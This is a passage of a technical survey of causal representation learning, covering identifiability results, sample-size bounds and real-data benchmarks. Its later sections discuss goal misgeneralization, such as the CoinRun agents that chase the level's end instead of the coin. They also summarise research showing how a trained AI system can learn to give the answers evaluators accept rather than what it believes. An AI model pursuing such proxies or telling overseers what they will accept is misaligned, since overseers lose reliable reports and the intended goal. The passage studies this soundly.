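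Squires and colleagues provide a hypothesis test for consequences of the single-target assumption, and report that in simulations it reliably detects whether data come from their model. A biologist could use such a test to drop unselective perturbations before estimating anything. Another option is to run a method without the target labels, then check whether the targets it finds agree with them. In the linear model, leaving out the labels loses only the names of the latent variables, which the analyst can restore at the end. Varici and colleagues argue that working without known targets matters most when interventions affect several latent variables, because a single label per environment is then incomplete.

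### Knowledge, number of interventions and remaining ambiguity

Except where noted in the table, the learner also needs observational data, interventions are perfect, and the mixing function and mechanisms can take any smooth form. Each result also assumes the regularity conditions described with it.

| What the learner knows | Interventions required | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and named targets | 1 per latent variable | stretching of each axis |
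| Graph and named targets, soft interventions | 1 per latent variable | mixing with ancestors |
| Graph and named sets of n targets | n + 1 per set without observational data; n with it if the set has no outside causes | mixing within each set |
| No arrows in the graph, named targets | d − 1 in total | stretching of each axis |
| No arrows in the graph, different but unnamed targets | d − 1 in total | order, stretching of each axis |
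| Which environments share a target, graph unknown | 2 per latent variable, no observational data | order, stretching of each axis |
| One unnamed target per environment, two latent variables, graph unknown | 1 per latent variable, under genericity | order, stretching of each axis |
| One unnamed target per environment, linear model, graph unknown | 1 per latent variable | order and units |
| Nothing about the shifts, linear non-Gaussian model, graph unknown | d sufficiently diverse environments, none of them necessarily observational | order, units, mixing with surrounding parents |

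## How well recovery works on finite and real data

The theorems so far assume that the learner knows the exact distribution of X in every environment. An experiment supplies only a finite sample from each, and real measurements may violate the assumptions about the mixing or the interventions. Sample size alone can be a serious obstacle, because many of the algorithms must determine the rank of a matrix from noisy estimates.

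### Why estimating a rank is difficult

In the linear algorithm, the difference between two precision matrices has rank 1 if the target has no parents and rank 2 if it has some. When the matrices are estimated, the difference almost always has full rank, because sampling error turns every zero eigenvalue into a small nonzero one. The algorithm therefore needs a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. But a weak causal link also produces a small eigenvalue, so no threshold works for every model.

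For example, let Z₂ = e₂ and Z₁ = −aZ₂ + e₁, with standard Gaussian noise, and let a perfect intervention replace Z₁ with independent noise of variance ¼. Suppose the measurements are the latent variables, although the learner doesn't know this. The interventional precision matrix minus the observational one then has rows (3, −a) and (−a, −a²). When a is small, one eigenvalue is close to 3 and the other is close to −4a²/3. The learner can detect the link from Z₂ to Z₁ only if the second eigenvalue can be distinguished from sampling error.

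| Coefficient a | Size of the smaller eigenvalue | Samples per environment at which its standard error is equally large | Samples at which a regression of Z₁ on Z₂ has a standard error as large as a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.21 | about 120 | about 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.053 | about 1,500 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | about 23,000 | 100 |

Halving the coefficient a multiplies the number of samples in the third column by roughly 16, because the eigenvalue depends on a². For the regression, which is possible only if the latent variables are known, the number grows by a factor of 4. At these sample sizes, the error is still as large as the signal. Reducing the error to a quarter of the eigenvalue takes 16 times as many samples, or about 370,000 per environment when a = 0.1. The genome-scale screen by Moonen and colleagues has a median of 402 cells per perturbation, and with that many cells the error would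 be as large as the signal for a coefficient of about 0.3.

The threshold matters too. With a = 0.4, the square of the largest singular value makes up 99.5 per cent of the sum of squares. That exceeds the 99 per cent threshold of Squires and colleagues, so their algorithm would leave Z₂ off the list of Z₁'s ancestors even with infinitely many samples. A higher threshold would keep this link but also add more false ones.

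This mistake doesn't affect the estimates of the mixing and the coefficients, because the algorithm computes them in a later step that doesn't use the list of ancestors. But that step depends on the order in which the algorithm finds the variables. The algorithm starts with the environment whose difference is closest to rank 1. If sampling error makes it start with the environment that targets Z₁, it treats the effect as the cause.

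### Error bounds for finite samples

Acartürk, Varici and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, derived the first bounds on how many samples interventional methods need. They assume linear mixing and one soft intervention per latent variable, and allow latent mechanisms of any smooth form. Their algorithm uses scores, the gradients of the log density, and recovers each latent variable up to mixing with its parents. Let N be the number of samples per environment, ε the error beyond this permitted mixing, and δ the probability of failure. Leaving out constants that depend on the model, it is enough if N is at least

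(√d/ε × log(d/δ))⁴

The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. For the ancestor relations, the required number of samples scales as (d log(d/δ))⁴, where d is the number of latent variables, so doubling d multiplies the requirement by at least 16.

One of the omitted constants also depends on d. The algorithm has to distinguish zero from nonzero eigenvalues in matrices that it builds from many different sets of environments. Ten environments form 1,024 sets. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue over all possible sets limits how much error the algorithm can tolerate. In simulations, Acartürk and colleagues found that this eigenvalue shrinks exponentially as d grows. The bound rises with the fourth power of the eigenvalue's reciprocal, so the real dependence on d may be far worse than it appears in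 the formula. The number of measurements had no effect on the constants.

Lee and colleagues obtain a faster rate in a different setting, where the latent mechanisms are linear and each intervention holds several latent variables constant. With n samples in total and p measurements, their bound on the average error in a column of the mixing matrix is proportional to

√(r log(pn)/n)

where r is the largest number of latent variables that vary in any environment. Halving this error takes about four times as many samples, and extra measurements cost almost nothing because p appears only inside the logarithm.

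This bound is looser than it needs to be for the mixing matrix. The model has no measurement noise and the targets don't vary, so every observation lies in the space spanned by the columns of the free variables. Once an environment has as many independent observations as free variables, those observations determine the space exactly. Under the stated assumptions, sampling error should therefore affect only the causal graph. The bound for the mixing matrix would be informative if the sensors were noisy, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

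To recover the graph, the method requires the smallest causal coefficient to exceed a multiple of √(d² log(pn)/n). Halving that coefficient or doubling d therefore requires about four times as many samples. The dependence on the coefficient is the same as in ordinary regression because the latent variables are already available at this stage.

The multiple depends heavily on conditioning, which is how unevenly the measurements vary in different directions. It contains the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrices of X. If this ratio is 10, the cube is 1,000, and the number of samples in the guarantee rises by a factor of a million. In the observational environment of the two-variable example, the ratio is about 270. Another factor grows as the columns of the mixing matrix become harder to tell apart. These guarantees cover the worst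 case, so typical errors may be much smaller, but nearly redundant measurements are a problem for any method that inverts a covariance matrix.

The −¼ exponent for single-node interventions comes from a kernel-based score estimator, which Acartürk and colleagues chose because it was the only one they knew of with a finite-sample guarantee. It therefore doesn't show that single-node interventions are statistically harder to use than multi-node ones. Their general theorem applies to any consistent estimator. For linear Gaussian latent variables, the score is minus the precision matrix times x, and the error of a sample precision matrix shrinks in proportion to N to the power −½, so the theorem gives the faster rate for single-node interventions too.

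### Simulations that satisfy the assumptions

Squires and colleagues tested their algorithm on 500 random models at each sample size, with five latent variables and ten measurements. Each possible arrow was present with probability 0.75, and the coefficients had absolute values between 0.25 and 1. In the perfect interventions, they raised the noise variances from 2–4 to 6–8 so that each intervention would have a noticeable effect. As the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000, the median errors in the mixing and the causal coefficients fell, and the share of models with every target correctly identified rose. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold and the interventions are strong. Even the smallest sample size is about six times the median of 402 cells mentioned above.

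Acartürk and colleagues simulated linear Gaussian models with three, five and ten latent variables and about 300 to 100,000 samples. When the score error was small, the probability of recovering the ancestor relations fell steadily as the logarithm of the error increased, and it levelled off at larger errors. They attribute this pattern to the algorithm's high sensitivity to errors in estimating ranks.

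Papers on nonlinear mixing usually report the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between recovered and true variables after matching them one to one. A perfect score is 1. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja and colleagues report scores close to 1 on synthetic data with polynomial mixing, using one do-intervention per latent variable. On images, where the mixing is not a polynomial, the score improved as they added do-interventions that set each latent variable to more values. Both results agree with their theorems.

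The mean correlation can be high even when identification fails. In the earlier example of a soft intervention mistaken for a perfect one, the learner returned Z₁ + ½Z₂ instead of Z₁, but the mean correlation would still be about 0.97.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, argue that the usual metrics have clear limitations and propose a score based on statistical tests. For each pair of a recovered and a true variable, they test whether the two are independent given all the other true variables. The score counts the test results that disagree with the identifiability theorem's predictions. In the example, Z₁ + ½Z₂ still depends on Z₂ when Z₁ is known, so with enough data the test detects the mixture. Even a perfect representation may not score zero. With two latent variables and a 5 per cent significance level, false alarms alone raise the score by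 up to 0.1 on average.

Each test gives only a yes or no, so the score doesn't measure how large a mixture is. With enough samples, a trace of Z₂ too small to matter in practice would count the same as ½Z₂. It is best to report the score with a measure of size, such as the regression coefficient of the recovered variable on each true one. Both measures require the true latent variables, so researchers can use them only in simulations and in experiments where they control those variables.

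### A controlled optical experiment

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests causal representation learning methods on a light tunnel that contains a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Other sensors measure the light intensity, the current the lamp draws and the angles of the filters. The latent variables are the three brightness levels and the two angles. The experimenters know their true values because they set them, but the methods have to recover them from the images and sensor readings.

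The images contain enough information to recover all five variables, and a network trained on the true values could do so from new images. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them, and reflections from their frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues also repeated every test with a simulator that produces similar images and readings without noise, which helps separate the effects of the real hardware from other causes of failure.

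Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, and none consistently recovered the latent variables. One was the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which trains a classifier to tell the environments apart and assumes linear Gaussian latent variables. To test it, Gamella and colleagues drew the lamp and filter settings from a linear Gaussian model and collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, one observational and five with an intervention on a single variable. Another was CITRIS, a time-series method that uses a record of the intervention targets. The table gives averages over five runs. R² is the share of a true variable's variance that the recovered variable can predict.

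| Method and measure | Best possible value | Simulator | Real tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive: differences between the true and estimated graphs | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching variable | 1 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for any other variable | 0 | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulator, although every run gave two errors in the graph. On the real images, the five runs produced very different graphs. Since the main difference between the two datasets is noise, Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. They suggest that the classifier may lack the statistical power to detect interventions when the images are noisy.

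The assumption that failed is therefore probably that the mixing function is deterministic. The theorem's extension to independent measurement noise doesn't apply, because the noise in the tunnel depends on the latent variables. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the sensors, and the relative strength of the noise depends on the filter angles. In any case, the published implementation assumes no noise.

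CITRIS failed on the simulator almost as badly as on the real tunnel, so noise can't be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect that a failure in one of the method's interacting parts may have affected the others. They also left out a step from the original experiments, which was to use the true latent variables to choose among trained models. A practitioner would have to leave it out too, because the true latent variables aren't available outside a benchmark.

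The third method, the multiview method, recovers the latent variables that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors, although this looks easier because each angle sensor reports its angle almost directly. The part of the network that processes images didn't learn the angles, although a network with the same architecture could learn them when given the true values. The method also failed on the simulator, and the cause is unknown.

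Two developers of the tested methods, Simon Buchholz and Dingling Yao, helped with the code for the contrastive and multiview methods. Gamella and colleagues published corrections after discussions with Yao's collaborator Francesco Locatello and his colleagues. They clarified why the tunnel's mixing is injective and withdrew an incorrect statement about the R² score for the multiview method. When latent variables are correlated, a good estimate of one also predicts the others to some extent, so a nonzero R² for the others does not by itself indicate failure. The corrections did not change the conclusion that the methods fail.

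The experimenters chose the distribution of the latent variables, so the experiment tests the assumptions about the mixing but not those about the causal mechanisms. Gamella and colleagues also caution that they couldn't try every network architecture or training procedure, so two of the three failures may be due to optimisation or sample size rather than the theory. This distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to use the published methods as they are.

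Datasets of this kind also have few latent variables. *CausalVerse* (2025) compares eleven benchmarks and lists the light tunnel with three to five latent variables, whereas its own simulated scenes have up to 129. The only benchmark in the comparison without known latent variables is a set of biological videos.

### Gene-perturbation data

Nobody knows the true latent variables of a cell, so researchers can't score a method on gene-perturbation data by comparing its output with them. Squires and colleagues instead evaluated their method in two ways on a dataset of 90,000 lung cancer cells, in which an earlier study had overexpressed 83 mutations of the cancer gene KRAS.

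First, they fitted their model to ten of the mutations and 100 genes, set the small coefficients to zero, and treated the result as the truth. The algorithm recovered this model from new data generated from it, but they used between 1 million and 100 million samples because the coefficients were smaller than in their other simulations. The original experiment has only about 1,100 cells per mutation. The algorithm can therefore work with realistic coefficients, but only with roughly a thousand times more data than the experiment provided. The test doesn't show whether real cells satisfy the assumptions of linearity and single-node perfect interventions, because the data were generated from a model that already satisfies them.

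Squires and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the real data for all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes in a group that regulates cell proliferation. Several mutations at positions 12 and 13 of the KRAS protein, which biologists already knew to be drivers of cancer, targeted latent variables with many connections. They then computed the latent variables for 589 lung cancer patients from another dataset and found that five of the variables were associated with survival, though they call the output exploratory.

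These findings are weak evidence that the latent variables are correct, because a mixture of two true variables can also predict survival. The algorithm also assumes no two environments share a target, so it assigns a separate latent variable to every mutation. Three of the mutations it highlights replace the amino acid at position 12, each with a different one. These three might well act on one mechanism with different strengths, but the algorithm would still assign them three separate variables.

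Sample size is a problem here too, because the analyst has to estimate a precision matrix for each mutation, and with 83 genes each matrix has 3,486 distinct entries. Inverting a sample covariance matrix also introduces a bias. For Gaussian data with known mean, the inverse is too large on average by a factor of n/(n − p − 1), where n is now the number of cells in the environment. With 83 genes, it is 26 per cent too large for 402 cells but only 2 per cent for 5,000. If an experiment has many more control cells than perturbed ones, the difference between the two estimated precision matrices would therefore have full rank even if the perturbation did nothing. The analyst can correct for the factor when the data are Gaussian, but gene counts generally aren't.

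### What can be checked without the true latent variables

**Rank tests.** To test whether each environment has a single target, Squires and colleagues calculate the share of the sum of squared singular values of the precision-matrix difference that comes from the two largest. They simulated 500 models with one target per environment and 500 with two, at 2,500 samples, and the test distinguished the two groups far better than chance. But it uses a fixed threshold and doesn't control the rate of false alarms. The analyst could estimate how much of the rest of the sum is sampling error by splitting the control cells at random into two halves, since the true difference between the halves is zero.

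The test can miss a weak off-target effect. If the third singular value is a tenth as large as the first, it contributes less than 1 per cent of the sum of squares, so the environment would pass at a 99 per cent threshold. As explained earlier, a rank of 2 also can't rule out two targets without parents or show that an intervention was perfect.

**Held-out environments.** An analyst can fit the model to some environments and test its predictions on the others. If the held-out environments combine interventions from the fitted ones, the analyst can predict them without recovering any latent variables, as explained earlier. In the linear model, the predicted precision matrix for two combined interventions with different targets is Θ₁ + Θ₂ − Θ₀. Every model that fits the separate environments makes this prediction, including models with the wrong latent variables, so a correct prediction is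 not evidence for the recovered variables.

A second perfect intervention on a known target is more informative, because only the target's new variance is unknown once the analyst has fitted the model. With ten latent variables, the precision matrix in latent coordinates has 55 distinct entries, which leaves 54 to check against the model's prediction. If the first intervention was soft, the recovered variable is a mixture, and the prediction fails unless the second intervention left the target with the same dependence on its parents. A biologist could use a second drug that acts on the same mechanism, or a different dose of the first drug if both doses remove the dependence completely.

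Neural-network methods start from random initial values, so an analyst can check a result by comparing several runs. The contrastive method's five different graphs for the light tunnel would have revealed a problem even without the true values. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the result is correct, since all five runs on the simulator had the same number of errors in the graph. The linear algorithm always gives the same answer on the same data, so the analyst would have to resample the cells to test its stability. Even then, if the analyst mistakes a soft intervention for a perfect one, every large resample gives nearly the same wrong mixture.

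## Telling an intended feature from a proxy

Recovering every latent variable correctly, without these errors, does not by itself make a system respond to the designer's intended feature rather than to a proxy. The theorems concern the distribution of the data, but the designer also has to specify which variable matters and get a trained system to pursue it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

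In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and went to the right end.

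Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Nobody had rewarded the agent for reaching the end, so the reward was not the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which a developer gives the system an imperfect proxy as its goal. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

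In CoinRun, the coin's position is the intended feature and the end of the level is the proxy, and the two coincided throughout training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But a little variation is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese in a maze game within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

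The identifiability theorems are not about agents or rewards, so applying them to this problem is an inference. The numerical examples that follow are also inferences unless they come from a named paper.

### Identification leaves open which feature is intended

Even in the best case, the learner recovers the latent variables in an unknown order. It might obtain two variables that correspond to the coin and the end of the level, with no indication of which the designer cares about. More data of the same kind can't resolve this, because a designer who wants the agent to get the coin and one who wants it to finish the level could collect identical datasets. A method that used only those datasets would give both designers the same answer, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

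The missing information can come from a named intervention target, from labels or from rewards. An experimenter who knows that only the coin was moved in one environment can name the variable targeted there. With labels, someone records the value of the intended feature for some observations, and the learner finds which recovered variable matches those values. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) provides two estimators for this matching step, one with finite-sample guarantees. In the paper's comparison, a neural network was slightly more accurate but needed 100 times as much computing time.

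A few labels can be enough to tell the intended feature from a proxy, but only if the two features differ in some of the labelled examples. Suppose both features have variance 1 and known units, and each label equals the intended feature plus independent noise of variance 1. If the features are independent, a learner that picks the better-fitting one after eight labels is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. If the proxy differs from the intended feature only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, getting the error rate below 5 per cent takes about 108,000 labels.

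### Rewards and the distance between goal and proxy

Rewards can identify the intended feature without any of the theory in the earlier sections. In the two-variable example, let Z₁ be the intended feature and Z₂ the proxy. X₁ and X₂ from a single environment aren't enough to identify them. But suppose each observation also comes with a reward equal to Z₁ plus independent noise. Regressing the reward on X₁ and X₂ then gives coefficients ½ and 1, and ½X₁ + X₂ equals Z₁. The learner doesn't need a second environment or a causal graph because it is looking for only one latent variable.

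This works as long as the two features sometimes come apart, but the amount of data depends heavily on how far. Let G be the intended feature, with variance 1, and let the proxy be

P = G + sU

where U is independent noise of variance 1, so s measures the typical distance between the two. The reward is G plus independent noise, also of variance 1. The learner fits the reward as aG + bP, and the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 0. With n samples, the variance of the estimate of b is approximately

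1/(ns²)

because only the part of P that G can't predict helps to separate the two weights, and that part has variance s². If the designer instead randomises the proxy, so that P is independent of G and has variance 1, the variance of the estimate is about 1/n.

| How the proxy varies in training | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 in the proxy's weight |
|---|---|
| Equal to the intended feature | no number is enough |
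| s = 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| s = 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Independent in 2 per cent of samples, equal in the rest | about 2,500 |
| Independent in every sample | 100 |

At s = 0.01, randomising the proxy reduces the number of samples needed 10,000-fold. The fourth row shows that a few clear exceptions can help more than a small difference in every sample. This is consistent with CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels had a large effect.

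Measurement error strengthens the case for randomising. Suppose the learner's values of G and P contain independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If s = 0.01, the errors are much larger than the difference between the features, and the regression gives each feature a weight of about one half, however many samples there are. If the proxy is random and independent of G, the weights on G and P are 0.99 and 0.

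In the linear model without measurement error, recovering G and P first does not reduce the number of samples needed, since a regression on X uses the same information. Causal representation learning could still help by identifying which latent variable each available intervention changes. Before collecting expensive rewards, the designer could then choose interventions that vary the features separately.

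### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

A regression finds the exact best fit, so with enough data it can use any difference between the features. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually get only close to the optimal policy. At s = 0.01, relying entirely on the proxy raises the mean squared error from 1 to just 1.0001, so a training process that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct this reliance.

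In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy as well as possible can lose more than a set amount of the intended reward there. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training can end with any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with this one. They prove only that this can happen. Whether it happens depends on which goals are easier for the agent to learn.

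They tested the prediction in three maze games in which the proxies were a corner, a dish that usually held the cheese, and keys that were useful only for opening chests. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the agents misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third. In the regression model, exceptions in 1 per cent of samples would give a standard error of 0.1 after about 5,000 samples. The comparison is loose, because a maze is much harder than a regression with two features, but it suggests that the agents did not fail for lack of information in the data.

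Alternatively, the trainer can choose levels by regret, which is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best achievable reward in that level. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the agent gets more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on any mixture of levels from the same collection. The most advanced version of their method worked even when only one in 100,000 levels in the underlying distribution was distinguishing.

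That version calculated the best achievable reward exactly for every level, which is rarely possible outside a small maze. When the method had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary random sampling in the game with keys and chests. The approach also assumes that the trainer can produce levels that distinguish the intended feature from the proxy, and that the rewards in those levels are reliable. It doesn't need latent variables, so causal representation learning would add most where the designer can't edit the world as easily as they can edit a maze.

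### Features that never come apart, and rewards that are wrong

At s = 0 the proxy equals the intended feature in every training example, and any weights with a + b = 1 fit equally well. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a more general form of this problem, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if the two goals require very different behaviour somewhere outside training, a method that may return any agent optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal there.

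An intended feature and its proxy can differ measurably and still lead an agent to the same choices. Suppose the agent always chooses between two options whose intended values differ by at least 1, and the proxy is always within 0.1 of the intended value. The option with the higher intended value then always has the higher proxy value too. A regression on the rewards could detect the difference between the features, but an agent that already chooses optimally would earn the same reward whichever one it pursued.

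Faulty rewards cause a different problem. If the reward is really 0.9G + 0.1P plus noise, the estimated weights approach 0.9 and 0.1, and randomising the proxy only makes the learner more certain of those weights. Friedl and colleagues study an extreme case in which people want an AI system to report what it believes about things they can't observe. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training gives the answers the evaluator would accept rather than the ones the agent believes.

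A system can learn a proxy even when all its feedback is correct. In their example, engineers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using only code simple enough for the engineers to judge without error. "Is the code correct?" and "Would an engineer call it correct?" then have the same answer throughout training. The answers differ only for code with subtle faults, which the engineers can't label reliably. The engineers therefore can't use rewards to separate the proxy from the intended feature, because the proxy is their own judgement.

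### Which feature causes the other

Without rewards or labels, the learner can separate the features only by means of the environments. If the interventions are perfect, and each feature is the target of one, the theorems allow full recovery under their other assumptions. If they are soft, the result depends on the causal direction. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that soft interventions can't rule out mixing with surrounding parents, and for an intended feature and a proxy this has the following consequences:

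| Causal relation | What the estimate of the intended feature may also contain | What the estimate of the proxy may also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature causes proxy | nothing | intended feature |
| Proxy causes intended feature | proxy | nothing |
| A third variable causes both | third variable | third variable |

The table applies when there are enough suitable soft interventions and no other latent variables. Under these conditions, an intended feature is easier to isolate when it causes the proxy than when the proxy causes it.

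If the sink and the mirror from the first section are both common because many of the photographs show bathrooms, the last row applies. An estimate of "sink" might contain some of "bathroom" but none of "mirror". The estimate would not change if someone took down the mirror, but it could be too high for a bathroom without a sink.

CoinRun arguably belongs in the second row, since the layout of the level determines where the coin goes. Placing the coin at random is then like a perfect intervention on the intended feature, while confining it to the last fifth of the level is more like a soft one. The replication succeeded with the softer change. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent also received rewards.

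Rewards can remove the ambiguity that soft interventions leave. Suppose the learner has recovered the proxy P and a mixture W = G + cP, with c unknown. If the reward is G plus independent noise, regressing the reward on W and P gives W − cP, which equals G. As before, G and P must not be perfectly correlated in the rewarded examples, and the more strongly they are correlated, the more samples the learner needs.

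### Varying only the proxy

A designer who suspects a particular proxy might vary it and leave everything else alone. If rewards are available, this is a very good experiment, since varying the proxy independently reduced the number of samples 10,000-fold. Without rewards, the experiment does not in general isolate the intended feature, because Squires and colleagues' result on missing interventions applies. If the proxy causes the intended feature, every mixture G + cP remains possible. If the proxy is an effect of the intended feature, two interventions of different strengths may be enough.

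*Concept Modulation Models* describes more generally what such an experiment can identify. In the paper's running example, each environment a multiplies a baseline density q by an exponential factor:

p(c | a) ∝ q(c) exp(f(a)·c)

Here c is the list of hidden quantities, which the paper calls concepts, and f(a) gives the strength and direction of the change. Suppose c consists of G and P, and the environments change only the entry of f(a) for P. The log density ratio between any two environments is then a constant plus a multiple of P. The learner can recover P from these ratios, up to units and a shift, but they contain no information about G.

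Nor does it help to vary both features if they always change together, because the separation condition for multi-node interventions then fails.

### Looking only for a stable predictor

Invariance-based learning is less ambitious than causal representation learning because it seeks only a predictor of a label or reward that works the same way in every environment, without trying to recover the other latent variables or the graph. Peters and colleagues (2016) developed an early version for measured variables, and Lee and colleagues cite it as related work on generalizing to new conditions.

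This approach can succeed where an ordinary regression on rewards fails. So far the proxy has not depended on the noise in the reward. Now suppose the reward is R = G + e, where e is noise of variance 1, and the proxy is an imperfect display of the reward, P = R + sU. The best predictor uses the display because it contains information about e. The regression gives the proxy a weight of 0.99 at s = 0.1 and 0.5 at s = 1. A predictor that uses G alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A learner who requires the same coefficients in every environment would therefore choose G, even though the proxy improves prediction in each one.

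Two environments are enough in this example, however many other latent variables there are. The learner also needs labels or rewards, though, and the environments have to differ in the right way. If s were 0.1 in both, the predictor that relies on the display would look just as stable as the one that uses G. To predict the effect of intervening on some other variable, the learner would need more of the causal model than a stable predictor provides. But the two fields overlap. According to *Concept Modulation Models*, Yao and colleagues (2025) unify many results in causal representation learning through a principle of invariance.

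### From identified features to a trained system

Suppose the designer has identified the coin's position correctly and rewards a new agent according to it. The original CoinRun agent already had this reward, and the new agent can make the same mistake if the coin is still at the end of every training level. Identifying a feature in the data affects a separately trained system only if the designer uses the feature to change the training examples, the rewards or the system's inputs.

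The system may not represent the intended feature. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help always improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after the agent had made a mistake. They found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin. But Langosco and colleagues' agent collected displaced coins somewhat more often than it would have by accident, so the coin may have weakly influenced it. If the internal state doesn't represent the coin, a designer can't redirect the agent by finding its "coin" variable and has to train it further.

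When several features fit the reward, which one the agent learns can depend on details of the training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which had the right colour but the wrong shape, 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also used maze agents that learned from pixels in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

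Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different target objects. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, nearly all of which it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Values from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second-stage target did not have.

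They explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until their sum reaches a fixed level, and raises the values of more salient features faster. A simplified version shows how an old goal can survive. Let all values start at zero, let every feature be equally salient, and let the fixed level be 1:

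| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Black cross | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Red cross, then black cross | ½ | ¼ | ¾ |

In the last row, the second stage starts with the black cross already worth ½, so the values of "black" and "cross" each have to rise by only ¼. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 1¼ and a black cross at 1, although it was most recently trained to reach the black one. In the same model, if shape is three times as salient as colour, shape receives nine tenths of the value after a single stage.

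Brown and Young caution that they used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. A version of the model that ignores the order of the stages predicts the choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Still, the results show that two agents with the same final task can have different goals because of what they learned before it, so a designer can't infer an agent's goal from the latent variables in its most recent training data alone.

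A designer could also give the system only the recovered intended feature as input. This prevents the system from using any part of the proxy that it can't work out from the intended feature. This is plausible for a classifier that needs only one feature. But a CoinRun agent has to see the terrain to avoid obstacles, and it can tell from the terrain where the level ends.

### Goals that are not latent variables

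One might object that many goals are not latent causal variables. "Fetch the coin" describes a relation between the agent and the coin over time. Honesty, as Friedl and colleagues define it, is a relation between an answer and a belief, since an honest answer gives the value the agent considers most probable. Honesty also seems to fail the first section's test of separate intervention, because it is hard to see how to change it without changing the answer or the belief.

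A goal may not be a variable inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues infer it from behaviour, by testing whether pursuit of some reward explains the agent's actions better than a policy without a goal. More than one goal can fit the same behaviour. Their CoinRun agent might have been heading right or towards a tall wall, and they needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

A goal can depend on several latent variables. For example, the distance between the agent and the coin depends on both of their positions. If the learner has recovered those variables, it can try to learn from rewards how the goal depends on them. But this still assumes that the world divides into causal variables that someone can intervene on one at a time.

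Concept-based methods drop that assumption. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), Rajendran and colleagues seek to unify causal representation learning with the study of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). *Concept Modulation Models* relies on how the distribution of the hidden concepts changes between environments, and doesn't require the concepts to form a causal graph. If the changes in the exponential example above span all directions of the concept space, the learner recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Individual concepts may stay mixed, but a goal that is a linear function of the true concepts is also a linear function of the recovered ones, apart from a constant. Rewards can then determine which function it is.

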